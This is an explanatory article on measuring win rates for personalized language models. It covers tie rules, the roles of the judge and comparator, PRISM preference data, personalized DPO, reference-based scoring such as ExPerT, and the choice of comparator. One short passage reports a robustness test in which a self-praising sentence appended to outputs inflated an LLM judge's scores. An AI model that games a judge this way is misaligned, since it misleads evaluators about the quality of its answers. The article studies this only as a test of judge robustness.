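# Win rates for personalized language models: choosing the comparison answer, the judging model and the error bars

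## What a win rate for personalized answers is

A win rate measures how often an answer from the language model under test (the candidate) is preferred to one from an opponent (the comparator) when both answer the same prompt. People can choose the better answer in each pair, but researchers often use another language model, the judge. The method suits conversation and open-ended writing, where there is no answer key.

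Personalization means fitting answers to one particular person, so the judge has to decide which answer this user would prefer instead of which answer is better. For that it needs a user profile made up of demographics, stated preferences, past choices or past writing. A judge that receives such a profile is a personalized judge.

### One comparison

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example built on real users' data. A user writes, "Drinking alcohol is not a sin." The same user had earlier said they wanted an assistant that behaves like a human being, is accurate about work and school, and is otherwise friendly and a good listener.

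The candidate is a model that Li and colleagues trained to adapt to individual users. Its answer treats the remark as a personal opinion, mentions that views on drinking vary with culture and upbringing, and asks why the user holds this one. The first comparator is a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, whose answer strays into suggestions for creative writing and word games. The second is the answer the user picked when talking to a set of chatbots in 2023, a short warning to drink responsibly. Li and colleagues think the candidate clearly meets the user's expectation best. This is arguable, because the candidate's answer is a little stiff and the user did pick the warning, though without seeing the candidate's version.

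To calculate the win rate, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers. Its prompt contained the user's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, the user's feedback on the conversation, and the choices the same user had made at other points. GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning before choosing the first answer, the second answer or a tie. They ran 76 of these comparisons for each pairing of models, drawn from 20 users.

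### From verdicts to a percentage

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as the probability that the candidate's answer is preferred to the comparator's, averaged over prompts and over the answers each gives. They also prove that, if only preference data are available, any score that rises with the probability of preference and weights prompts and answers by how often they occur must be a win rate, allowing for a rescaling of the probabilities. A win rate therefore depends on the set of prompts and the comparator, and is not a property of the candidate alone. For personalized answers, the average is also taken over users, and the probability of preference depends on the user.

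In Zhang and Ranganath's definition one answer always wins. Real judges also call ties, and the evaluator has to decide what a tie is worth. With W wins, L losses and T ties for the candidate, most rules fit one formula:

win rate = (W + c × T) / (W + L + T)

Here c is the credit for a tie. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, sets c at one half. Li and colleagues set it at 1, so a tie counts as a win for both sides. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of language models as judges, drop ties from some of their win rates, which leaves W / (W + L). *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, gives neither side credit for a tie but still counts it in the denominator.

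The choice looks like bookkeeping, but it moves the neutral point, meaning the score that two equally good models would each get.

| Tie rule | Equal models: 40 wins, 40 losses, 20 ties | Better candidate: 50 wins, 30 losses, 20 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 50% | 60% |
| A win for both | 60% | 70% |
| Ties dropped | 50% | 62.5% |
| A win for neither | 40% | 50% |

If two equal models tie in a share t of the comparisons, each wins (1 − t)/2 of them outright. Counting ties as wins for both models therefore gives each a score of (1 + t)/2, which is 60% when a fifth of the comparisons are ties. Li and colleagues use this rule and take 50% as the mark to reach. Their personalized models score between 60.5% and 65.8% per comparison. A score of 60.5% means the models are equal if 21% of the comparisons were ties, but it means a real lead if hardly any were. An evaluator who uses this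 rule should at least report both models' scores, which add up to 1 + t, so that the reader can work out the tie share.

Tie shares of that size are common, at least when people vote. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, and found that roughly 30–40% were draws. If each draw counted as a full win for both sides, the neutral point would be 65–70%. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. So changing the prompts can shift the tie share, and with it the neutral point, even when the models stay the same.

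Giving half credit for ties keeps the neutral point at 50%, but every tie pulls the score toward that point, so a test full of easy prompts will understate a good candidate's advantage. Dropping ties avoids this, but the result then describes only the prompts on which the judge saw a difference. Some ties also result from the judging procedure. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite order, and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Half credit seems the least misleading default, provided the evaluator reports the wins, losses and ties alongside the percentage, as *ORAV* does.

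The win rate also depends on whether one counts comparisons or users. Li and colleagues report both. For the per-user rate, they find which model won more often for each user, then count users. On the same 76 verdicts, one of their models scores 61.8% per comparison and 70% per user against the answers users had picked.

### Two jobs for a strong model, two for a reference

In this procedure, a strong model such as GPT-4 can supply the answers to beat (the comparator), decide whether the candidate has beaten them (the judge), or do both. The meaning of the win rate depends on which role GPT-4 played, and readers can't tell that from a bare mention of GPT-4 in a results table. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) explains that the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the comparator and, by default, as the judge.

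The jobs can also overlap in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and their users picked the comparators from the answers of a pool of chatbots that included GPT-4, so some comparators came from the judge's own model family. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the comparator is the base model, but for some experiments Claude Haiku 4.5 both simulates the users who reply to the candidate and judges the outcome. A candidate that suits users as Haiku simulates them will tend to get both favorable replies and favorable judgments.

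Reference responses, which are fixed answers used as a standard, can also be used in two ways. The judge can choose between the reference and the candidate's answer, or it can compare two other answers with the reference as an example of a good answer. Zheng and colleagues tested the second use on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) extends the idea to pairwise judging of tasks that have no checkable solution.

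In personalized evaluation, a user's past picks can serve as evidence of the user's taste or as the answer that a new one is compared against. Li and colleagues used them for both. They put picks from other turns in the judge's prompt and used the pick from the current turn as the comparison answer. Keeping the two separate is important because a judge that has been shown which answer the user picked has little left to predict. The separation was not quite complete, since the prompt also included the user's feedback on the conversation that the comparison came from.

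### Preference data and the PRISM dataset

Those picks come from preference data. Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the answer a person preferred (the chosen response) and one they liked less (the rejected response). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) reproduce a typical record in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a current source. The user chose GPT-4's reply.

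Preference fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with such pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the common method, known as DPO. It makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting version, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. (The DPO literature calls the starting version the "reference model", which is unrelated to a reference response.) Li and colleagues' variant, personalized DPO, adds a small learned representation of each user, so the model can answer the same prompt differently for different people.

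Their data came from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It is one of the few public datasets that link preferences to detailed profiles of the people who expressed them. The participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, and they skewed White, Western and educated. Each first completed a survey that asked for demographics, a short statement of personal values, instructions for how an AI model should behave, and ratings of how much qualities such as factuality or creativity mattered.

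Each participant was then asked to have six conversations with the models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant never saw. The top-rated model continued the conversation alone and gave two versions of each further answer. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

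The answers in PRISM came from 21 models from 2023, which were instructed to stay within 50 words. A chosen response used as a comparator is therefore the best of a handful of short answers from that year, and falls some way short of the best answer the user could imagine. In the opening turn, it beat answers from up to three other models. In later turns, it beat only a second sample from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that scores in those turns were closer together. Li and colleagues treat every turn as one comparison, so their chosen responses include both clear favorites and answers that users barely preferred.

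### Where the practice came from

The practice of comparing a model's answers with chosen responses, using a GPT model as judge, goes back to the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues had no true measure of quality for real tasks, so they used win rates, with GPT-4 as judge in place of human evaluators. For summaries of Reddit posts, the comparison answer was a summary written by a person. DPO won about 61% of the time, and PPO, the established reinforcement-learning method, won about 57%. For dialogue, the comparison answer was the chosen response in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on it.

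The DPO paper also checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of people. When human raters compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, DPO won 58% of the time. GPT-4 gave DPO 54% when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not, so the wording of the prompt decided which method appeared to be ahead. The prompt without it agreed with the humans slightly more often on single verdicts (70% against 67%), yet its win rate was further from theirs. High agreement on single verdicts does not guarantee an accurate win rate, because the errors may all favor the same method.

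GPT-4's agreement with people was about as high as people's agreement with each other, both here and in Zheng and colleagues' study, where it exceeded 80%. This makes it reasonable to use GPT-4 in place of raters in general, but it is little evidence about whether GPT-4 can stand in for a specific person.

### Why the right verdict depends on the user

When the aim is a generally good summary, an evaluator can treat disagreement between raters as noise and average it out. Evaluations of personalized answers need to study that disagreement instead. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users asking about genetic editing. One prefers efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects, while the other prefers to hear that gene editing is like a smart eraser for mistakes in a recipe. If a judge picks the better answer without knowing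 who asked, its choice will be wrong for one of these users.

PRISM has real examples of this. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of people who had asked practically the same question, and their preferences still differed. These people included seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. In the representative US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, even though participants chose from at most four models.

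Li and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled preference comparisons reproduces the majority vote. They also show the effect in a simulation where seven raters preferred longer summaries and three preferred shorter ones. A model trained with ordinary DPO ranked pairs of summaries correctly 75% of the time for the majority and 25% of the time for the minority, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

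A judge without user profiles can make the better system appear to lose. Suppose that 70 users in 100 want long answers and 30 want short ones. The comparator gives everyone a long answer, and the candidate gives each user the kind they want. If the users judged the answers, the candidate would have 70 ties and 30 wins, a win rate of 65% when a tie counts as half a win. If the judge had no profiles and preferred long answers, as most of the users do, the candidate would have 70 ties and 30 losses, or 35%.

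The usual remedy is to give the judge a profile of the user, which helps only as far as the judge can predict the user's preferences from it. The other remedy is to ask the users themselves, but this is rare. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that published research typically tests personalization methods on users simulated by a language model. They returned to the PRISM participants two years later, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, judged models trained on their own earlier choices.

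## Comparing with the answer the user chose or wrote

A chosen response is an attractive comparison answer because the person the candidate is meant to suit preferred it, which can't be said of an answer from GPT-4, and because it stays the same from one evaluation to the next. But the user compared it only with the few answers shown beside it. The user never saw the candidate, so the data do not show whether they would have preferred it, and the judging model has to estimate this.

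*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracking a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. The paper describes the chosen response as the option the user preferred among those displayed, and says it is not "an absolute gold response".

### What the user's choice establishes

In PRISM, the answer with the highest slider score became the chosen response, however low that score was. If two opening answers tied for the top score, the software picked one at random. The dataset includes the scores, so evaluators can report win rates separately for chosen responses with high and low scores. This would be sensible because a win over an answer that the user placed near "Terrible" means little.

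In another way, the chosen response is hard to beat, because the user has already done some personalization by picking the best of four answers. If the candidate were a fifth model of the same standard, as likely as any of the others to produce the answer this user likes best, its true win rate against the chosen response would be only 20%. In later turns, where PRISM offered two answers, it would be 33%. A true win rate of 50% therefore means that the candidate is well ahead of a typical model among those the user chose from.

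This reasoning assumes that the judge can predict what the user would say. A judge that guessed at random would give every candidate a 50% win rate, so a weak candidate can reach 50% just because the judge is bad at predicting the user.

PRISM's answers date from late 2023, so a candidate built on a later model may win because that model is better in general. To check this, the evaluator has to run the later model without personalization against the same chosen responses.

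### Personalized DPO against PRISM's chosen responses

These points affect how to read the PRISM experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with ordinary DPO and three copies with personalized DPO (P-DPO). One P-DPO model learned a separate representation for each user, and the other two built each user's representation as a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 shared components. All four models also received the user's demographics and stated preferences as text, so any advantage of P-DPO should come from what it learned from people's choices.

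Li and colleagues kept some users out of training and split the other users' conversations between training and testing, which gave 6,431 training turns and 3,982 test turns. They calculated the win rates on 76 test turns from 20 users, ten of whom had choices in the training data. GPT-4o played the part of each user, and a tie counted as a win for both sides.

| Candidate | Against chosen responses, per comparison | Against chosen responses, per user | Against ordinary DPO, per comparison | Against ordinary DPO, per user |
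|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42.1% | 25% | – | – |
| P-DPO, separate representations | 60.5% | 55% | 64.5% | 60% |
| P-DPO, 10 components | 61.8% | 70% | 61.8% | 60% |
| P-DPO, 100 components | 60.5% | 60% | 65.8% | 65% |

The per-user figures rest on fewer than four comparisons per user on average, so a single verdict can decide whether a user counts for or against the model. The percentages also look more precise than they are, since 60.5% against the chosen responses is 46 of 76 comparisons and 61.8% is 47. The three versions of P-DPO are therefore practically level, although their per-user figures range from 55% (11 users) to 70% (14 users).

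Li and colleagues treat 50% as parity and conclude that all three versions of P-DPO outperform the chosen responses and that ordinary DPO does not. The conclusion about ordinary DPO is safe as far as the judge can be trusted. Ties could only raise its score, but it reached only 42%, so it lost 44 of the 76 comparisons outright.

The conclusion about P-DPO depends on the share of ties, which the paper does not report. P-DPO lost 29 or 30 comparisons, and the other 46 or 47 are an unknown mix of wins and ties. If GPT-4o called ties in 30–40% of comparisons, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, a score of 60.5% would fall to 40.5–45.5% with half credit for ties, and the chosen responses would be ahead. GPT-4o may well have called far fewer ties.

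The candidate's answer and the chosen one may also differ in length. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the participants. If the candidate has no such limit, the comparison brings back the length difference that the instruction was meant to remove. Li and colleagues report no answer lengths for PRISM. In the one example they print, the remark about drinking alcohol, P-DPO's answer has 54 words, the chosen response 31 and ordinary DPO's answer nearly 120. Training on PRISM's short answers may not keep a model brief. In the later PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that it made a very similar model more verbose.

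The user may also want a longer answer. Li and colleagues reproduce a judge's prompt that quotes a user praising a model for "very complete answers". GPT-4o could reasonably pick the fuller answer for this user, but the user formed that opinion on answers of about 50 words. Length alone probably doesn't explain the results, because ordinary DPO wrote by far the longest answer in the example and still lost more often than it won overall. Still, the evaluator could easily have given the candidates the same 50-word instruction, or at least reported word counts for both sides.

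It is also unclear why P-DPO beat ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to unstated preferences that P-DPO had learned from users' choices. But ten of the 20 users were new to the model. For a new user, P-DPO uses a generic representation shared by everyone, together with the text that ordinary DPO also receives. Any lead on these users must have another cause, such as better training overall. The published table combines both groups, so a reader can't see whether P-DPO did better on the users it had learned about.

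Another version of P-DPO, trained without the text about users, shows how much results from such small samples can vary. On the same 20 users, it scored 51.3% against ordinary DPO, which Li and colleagues count as outperforming DPO. That score represents 39 wins or ties and 37 losses, so if at least three of those 39 were ties, it lost more often than it won. When they tested it on 70 users and 256 turns, it scored 65.4%.

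The experiment best supports ranking P-DPO above ordinary DPO. Against the same 76 chosen responses and with the same judge, P-DPO lost about 30 times and ordinary DPO lost 44 times. The experiment is much weaker evidence that P-DPO matches what people preferred. Even the ranking depends on GPT-4o's estimate of each user's preferences, and when PRISM participants later judged for themselves, Kirk and colleagues found only a marginal advantage for personalized training over pooled training.

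### Measuring closeness to the choice

An evaluator can use a chosen response without making it the opponent. Shen and colleagues measure whether a new answer is more like the one the user picked than like the ones the user passed over:

score = similarity to the chosen response − highest similarity to any rejected response

All the answers the user could choose from respond to the same prompt, so any sensible new answer will resemble the chosen one to some extent. The subtraction removes much of this shared content and leaves what distinguished the chosen answer from the others. The judge only has to rate how similar two texts are, rather than predict whether the user would have preferred an answer they never saw. Shen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to rate similarity on a scale from 0 to 5.

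They applied the score to 50 PRISM users who each had more than 20 turns. After 20 turns of learning about the user, their own method averaged 0.07, and four rival methods ranged from −0.01 to −0.34. An answer written with no knowledge of the user has an expected score below zero, because the formula subtracts the similarity to the closest rejected answer. An opening turn can have three rejected answers, and an uninformed answer will often be closer to one of them than to the single chosen response. The scores can rank methods on the same data, but a negative score doesn't show that a method moved away from what users liked.

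The method has another weakness, which matters more as models improve. The user may prefer a new answer to all the ones they were originally offered, but if it resembles none of them, it would score close to zero. Similarity to a past choice can therefore show that a model has learned the user's taste within the range of the old answers, but not that it has improved on them.

### Text the user wrote

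Some evaluations have a better reference response, the text the user actually wrote. LaMP and LongLaMP, its successor for longer texts, are widely used benchmarks of this kind. Each test case contains a task, a collection of the user's earlier writing and the text the user wrote for that task. For a product review, the model receives the user's past reviews and writes the next one, and the evaluator compares the result with the real review. Other tasks include writing headlines, scientific abstracts and emails.

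Comparing with an answer the user wrote avoids the problem of having only a few answers to choose from, because the user could have written anything. It also gives the evaluator direct evidence of the user's style and of what they considered worth saying. But the same person might have written many other answers that day, and a model's answer can differ from this one and still suit the user's taste.

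The user's text may also be poor. In *MIRROR*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on personalization has concentrated on imitating users' style and neglected accuracy, completeness and usefulness. A model scored on closeness to the user's text does well by reproducing a thin or careless review. They therefore use some measures based on the user's text and others in which a judge rates qualities such as coherence and relevance without it.

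The larger difficulty is that such texts usually don't exist. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a benchmark for adapting style to the user, points out that people who talk to an assistant read its answers rather than write them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether God exists has not written an answer of their own, and the style of their question may be a poor guide to the style they like to read. Someone who types short, careless messages may want long, careful replies. Results from LaMP or LongLaMP therefore support claims about writing in a user's place much better than claims about answering that user's questions.

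### How ExPerT compares two texts

An evaluator who has a text the user wrote still needs a way to measure how close the model's output is to it. The older approach counts shared words, but this barely detects personalization. Lai and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write abstracts and scored them with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with the author's real abstract. The model scored 0.372 without personalization and 0.381 when its prompt included examples of the author's earlier writing. A paper's topic determines much of the vocabulary in its abstract, whoever writes it.

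Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, use a language model to compare the two texts in smaller pieces. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model lists the aspects of each text, meaning the separate points it covers, and attaches to each aspect the sentences that express it.
2. **Matching.** For every aspect of the user's text, the model looks for the best counterpart in the generated text, or answers that there is none. It then does the same in the other direction.
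3. **Comparison.** For each matched pair, the model decides whether the sentences agree in content and, in a separate prompt, whether they agree in writing style. It has to give a reason each time. In the version that worked best, a pair scores 1 if both agree, one half if only one does, and 0 otherwise.
4. **Scoring.** Recall is the average score over the aspects of the user's text, where an aspect without a counterpart scores 0. Precision is the same average over the aspects of the generated text. The final score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

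Suppose a user's review of a kettle has four aspects: speed, noise, price and a loose lid. The generated review has five, of which three match. One pair agrees in content and style, and two agree in content only, which makes 2 points. Recall is 2/4 = 0.5, precision is 2/5 = 0.4, and the final score is about 0.44. Recall is lower because the model did not mention the lid, and precision is lower because it included two aspects that the user did not.

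ExPerT gives each text its own score. To get a win rate, the evaluator scores the candidate and its opponent against the user's text, which serves only as the reference, and counts how often the candidate scores higher. An advantage of this method is that the order of the two answers cannot affect the result. When Salemi and colleagues asked the same model, Gemma 2 27B, to choose directly between two outputs, swapping their order changed its choice in 88% of cases.

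To test ExPerT, Salemi and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs of generated texts from LongLaMP tasks. ExPerT matched the majority judgment on 74% of the pairs. Two simpler methods, in which a language model scores the whole text at once, matched it on 69%, a difference of five pairs. Three measures of word overlap matched it on 47–50%, no better than chance. Salemi and colleagues had picked pairs on which the measures disagreed, which makes differences between measures easier to see. Agreement on an ordinary sample could therefore be quite different.

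A more basic limitation is that the annotators only judged which output came closer to the user's text in content and style. They could do this without knowing the user, and they had not written the texts themselves. The experiment shows that ExPerT measures closeness roughly as people see it. It does not show that the author would have preferred the closer output, although Salemi and colleagues themselves say that only the author can reliably assess it.

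The average ExPerT score fell steadily as more of the user profiles were replaced with other people's and the texts were generated again, which is some evidence that the score responds to personalization. This check is useful and needs no annotators, and other evaluators could copy it. It doesn't show whether the wrong profile spoiled the style or the content, since another person's reviews also mention different things. Content seems to count for more in ExPerT generally, since the content decisions alone agreed with the annotators on 71% of pairs and the style decisions alone on 62%.

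Comparing with a reference also makes the score harder to manipulate. When Salemi and colleagues added a sentence to each output claiming that it was the best possible answer, scores from one of the simpler methods rose by up to 24%, while ExPerT's fell by up to 43%. ExPerT's scores probably fell because the added sentence counts as an extra aspect with no counterpart in the user's text.

### How much a reference helps the judge

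ExPerT always has a reference, so its results can't show how much worse a judge would be without one. The best evidence on this comes from outside personalization. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models plan, draft and revise long texts, using a benchmark of four writing tasks based on professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts. To check their judge, GPT-5.2, Feng and colleagues had 36 people with a background in writing rate model outputs for 200 of the benchmark's assignments. They then paired the outputs and counted how often the judge and the human raters scored the same one higher. The full judge had a scoring guide, a list of desirable traits and a reference text, which they removed one at a time.

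| Task | Full judge | Without scoring guide | Without traits | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text from a brief | 92% | 72% | 76% | 56% |
| Write a text from an outline | 88% | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Fill in a missing passage | 88% | 76% | 78% | 72% |

Removing the reference reduced agreement the most on every task. The drop was smallest when the judge could see the text around a missing passage, and largest when the judge had only a short brief, where agreement fell almost to chance. A reference seems to matter most when the task gives little indication of what a good answer would be. This is often true of personalized evaluation, because a prompt such as "Drinking alcohol is not a sin" gives few clues about the reply this user wants.

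The size of the effect may not carry over to personalized judging. Feng and colleagues started from the professional texts and worked backward to the assignments, so each reference fitted its assignment unusually well. They also replaced the professional text with a model's output in the 10.5% of cases where the output won a blind comparison. Researchers can't replace a user's own review this way, because its value lies in who wrote it. And the judge in *RAVEL* had to recognize good writing, while a personalized judge has to recognize what one person likes. A user's text could help even more with that, since the judge has few other sources, but the experiment did not test this.

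### Which reference to use

When the model writes on the user's behalf, text the user wrote is the right reference, and the judge should use it as evidence. It makes little sense as a competing answer, because the judge would have to decide whether the user prefers the model's review to their own, and a polished review could win while sounding nothing like the user. If quality matters as well as likeness, the evaluator should measure quality separately, as Lai and colleagues do.

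When people read the answers, the nearest equivalent is the response they chose for the same prompt. The evaluator can show the judge this response as evidence of what the user preferred on that question, then have it compare two other answers, for example one from the personalized model and one from the same model without personalization. The judge should also be given the rejected answers, because the chosen response alone does not show what the user liked about it. The conversation must not have been in the candidate model's training data, or the candidate may win by repeating it.

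Using the chosen response as the opponent suits a narrower purpose, testing whether a system now gives users a better answer than the best one they were offered before. A company could reasonably test a new model this way against the answers its own users picked last month, since those would be recent and of normal length. PRISM's answers are short and date from 2023, so a win over them means less, and the chosen responses are more useful as a fixed opponent for ranking several candidates. For many prompts, the user has neither written nor chosen an answer, so the opponent has to be an answer from another model.

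## Comparing with a stronger model or with the unpersonalized model

Four comparators are common when the opposing answer comes from a model, and they suit different questions.

| Comparator | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| A stronger model's default answer | Would the user do better with the candidate than with a good general assistant? |
| The same model without user information (the unpersonalized baseline) | Does knowing about the user improve the answers? |
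| The same model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences | Does learning from each user's own choices add anything to learning from everyone's? |
| The same model told the user's true preferences | How does the method compare with simply knowing what the user wants? |

Researchers often call a model that knows the true preferences an oracle. An oracle is mainly available in simulations, where the experimenters wrote the preferences.

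### One candidate, three win rates

Li and colleagues compared one personalized model with three of these comparators, and their results show how much the win rate depends on the comparator. In their dataset, Personalized Soups, GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers according to six written preferences, which form three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Li and colleagues treated each preference as one user. They trained Tulu 7B, a small open model, with personalized DPO on roughly 8,000 comparisons per user, without ever stating the preferences in words. The personalized model and the comparators then answered 50 new instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers with the user's true preference in its prompt.

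| What the user prefers | Win rate against the original model | Against ordinary DPO on everyone's choices | Against the original model told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a schoolchild could follow | 91.7% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| Answers only a PhD student could follow | 86.4% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Concise answers | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Very informative answers | 59.6% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
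| Friendly, witty answers | 96.0% | 100% | 59.1% |
| Unfriendly answers | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |
| Average | 88.9% | 90.9% | 70.2% |

The candidate is the same in every column, yet its average drops by about 20 points once the comparator's prompt states what the user wants. (The percentages also suggest that ties dropped out of the count. With 50 instructions, the published figure of 59.57% is only possible as 28 wins out of 47.)

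Ordinary DPO was no harder to beat than the original model. This is unsurprising, because every preference in the training data has an opposite and the two largely cancel out when pooled. Real users agree about much more, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that personalized training had a marginal advantage among PRISM participants. A model trained on pooled preferences is therefore harder to beat when those preferences come from real people than it was here.

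The comparison with the original model does not isolate the effect of user information, since the candidate also had extra training. Li and colleagues had a closer baseline available, which was the same trained model with its generic representation for new users in place of the user's own. In their experiment on summaries, this version wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO, as it should, but they did not compare against it in the six-user test.

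Li and colleagues describe the performance of the model that was told the user's preference as the best their method aims for. But the candidate beat it for five of the six users, so the instructed model is not an upper limit. A model of this size follows a one-sentence instruction imperfectly, while the candidate had learned from thousands of GPT-4's choices, and GPT-4 then judged its answers. The comparison with the instructed model is still the most useful of the three in practice, because a user who knows what they want can simply type the instruction.

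### When nearly every verdict is a win

In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure, an average win rate of 94.2% against the unpersonalized model. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small reward model during the conversation. In each round, the system writes two answers, one that follows the current estimate of the user's taste and one that also tries options where that estimate is uncertain. The user picks one, the reward model learns from the choice, and its scores guide the wording of later answers.

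The average covers 36 settings, one for each combination of three open models, three sets of prompts and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). GPT-4o played the user during training and then judged the results. As the judge, it had instructions to choose the answer that fitted the preference better and not to consider general quality.

A model that can't know the user wants concise answers will lose most of these comparisons, so a 94.2% win rate against it is less impressive than it sounds. Qu and colleagues also tested the same models with the preference added to the prompt, and their win rate averaged 88.6% across the 36 settings. A sentence stating the preference is therefore enough to produce most of the lead over the unpersonalized model.

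Win rates this high also make differences between methods hard to see. In one setting, where Llama 3.1 8B had to write concisely, all five methods scored between 96.2% and 97.4%, a gap of about seven prompts out of 548. One of the five, introduced in *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the stated preference and amplifies the difference. Another only puts the preference in the prompt.

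A separate reward model, which scores how strongly an answer fits the preference, gave the same five methods scores between 0.44 and 0.67, with Amulet and T-POP well ahead. The win rate did not show this gap because it records only whether an answer was more concise than the unpersonalized one, not by how much. Win rates also depend on the judge. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of GPT-4o, the five ranged from 73.4% to 98.2%.

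The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, shows why this happens. It assigns each competitor a strength, and a fixed gain in strength multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent. Suppose an improvement raises a candidate's odds by half. Against an equal opponent, the win rate rises from 50% to 60%. Against an opponent that the candidate already beats 95% of the time, the odds rise from 19 to 28.5, but the win rate rises only to 96.6%. Detecting the second change takes roughly six times as many comparisons. Improvements are also hard to detect when the comparator is so strong that it beats every candidate almost every time.

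Averages over users can hide this problem. In Li and colleagues' test, the candidate won every counted comparison with the original model for the user who wanted concise answers, so a better method could not have scored higher for that user. For the user who wanted very informative answers, it won about 60%.

### Strong default answers and real users

A stronger model's default answer is harder to beat and closer to what users can already get. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used GPT-4o's default answers in a small study with real users. Their method, PReF, assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to a few shared qualities. It first learns scoring functions for those qualities from many users' choices, then estimates a new user's weights from a handful of comparisons:

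user's score for an answer = weight 1 × quality 1 + weight 2 × quality 2 + …

Each of 28 volunteers compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version of it personalized for them, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that it accounts for differences between volunteers.

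The candidate was a reworked GPT-4o answer, so the default was also close to an unpersonalized baseline, and the result is fairly direct evidence that the personalization helped. If the candidate had been built on a different model, it could also have won because that model was better.

PReF did better with simulated users and a language model as judge, with a win rate against the initial model's answers of 77% after five choices and 85% after 20. The lower figure from real people doesn't prove that the simulated one is inflated, since the comparisons differed in other ways. But each simulated user had just two traits, such as a liking for long or formal answers, and the scoring functions came from data about users like these, so they are unlikely to fit real people as well.

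*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) reports a much larger study, which recruited 960 people for tests on food questions and on images. The system writes 20 answers to a question and asks the user to choose between pairs of them until it can predict which of the 20 the user would like best. That pick is compared with GPT-4o's answer at zero temperature, which removes most of the randomness from sampling. On the food questions, participants who followed their own taste preferred the system's pick 79.2% of the time after five choices and 85.8% after ten. For participants who played an assigned character, the figures were 82.5% and 89.2%.

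This study's best feature is a control that other evaluators could copy. Pădurean and colleagues also asked each participant to compare the GPT-4o answer with a random pick from the same 20 answers, and the random pick won only 44% of the time. The pool was therefore no better on average than the comparator, and the gain came from the selection. Some of the selection may have favored answers that anyone would like, which is a separate problem from the comparator's strength. Participants had also probably seen and chosen the winning answer several times before the final comparison, while GPT-4o's answer was new to them, which could have made them more likely to stick with their choice.

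In the simulated part of the study, Pădurean and colleagues also used full knowledge of the simulated user to select the best answer in the pool, and measured its win rate against the same GPT-4o answer. Unlike the win rate of Li and colleagues' oracle, this one is an upper limit for any method that selects from the pool, apart from noise in the judging. Readers can judge whether 80% is a good or mediocre result by comparing it with this limit and with the win rate of a random pick.

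### Evidence on choosing a common opponent

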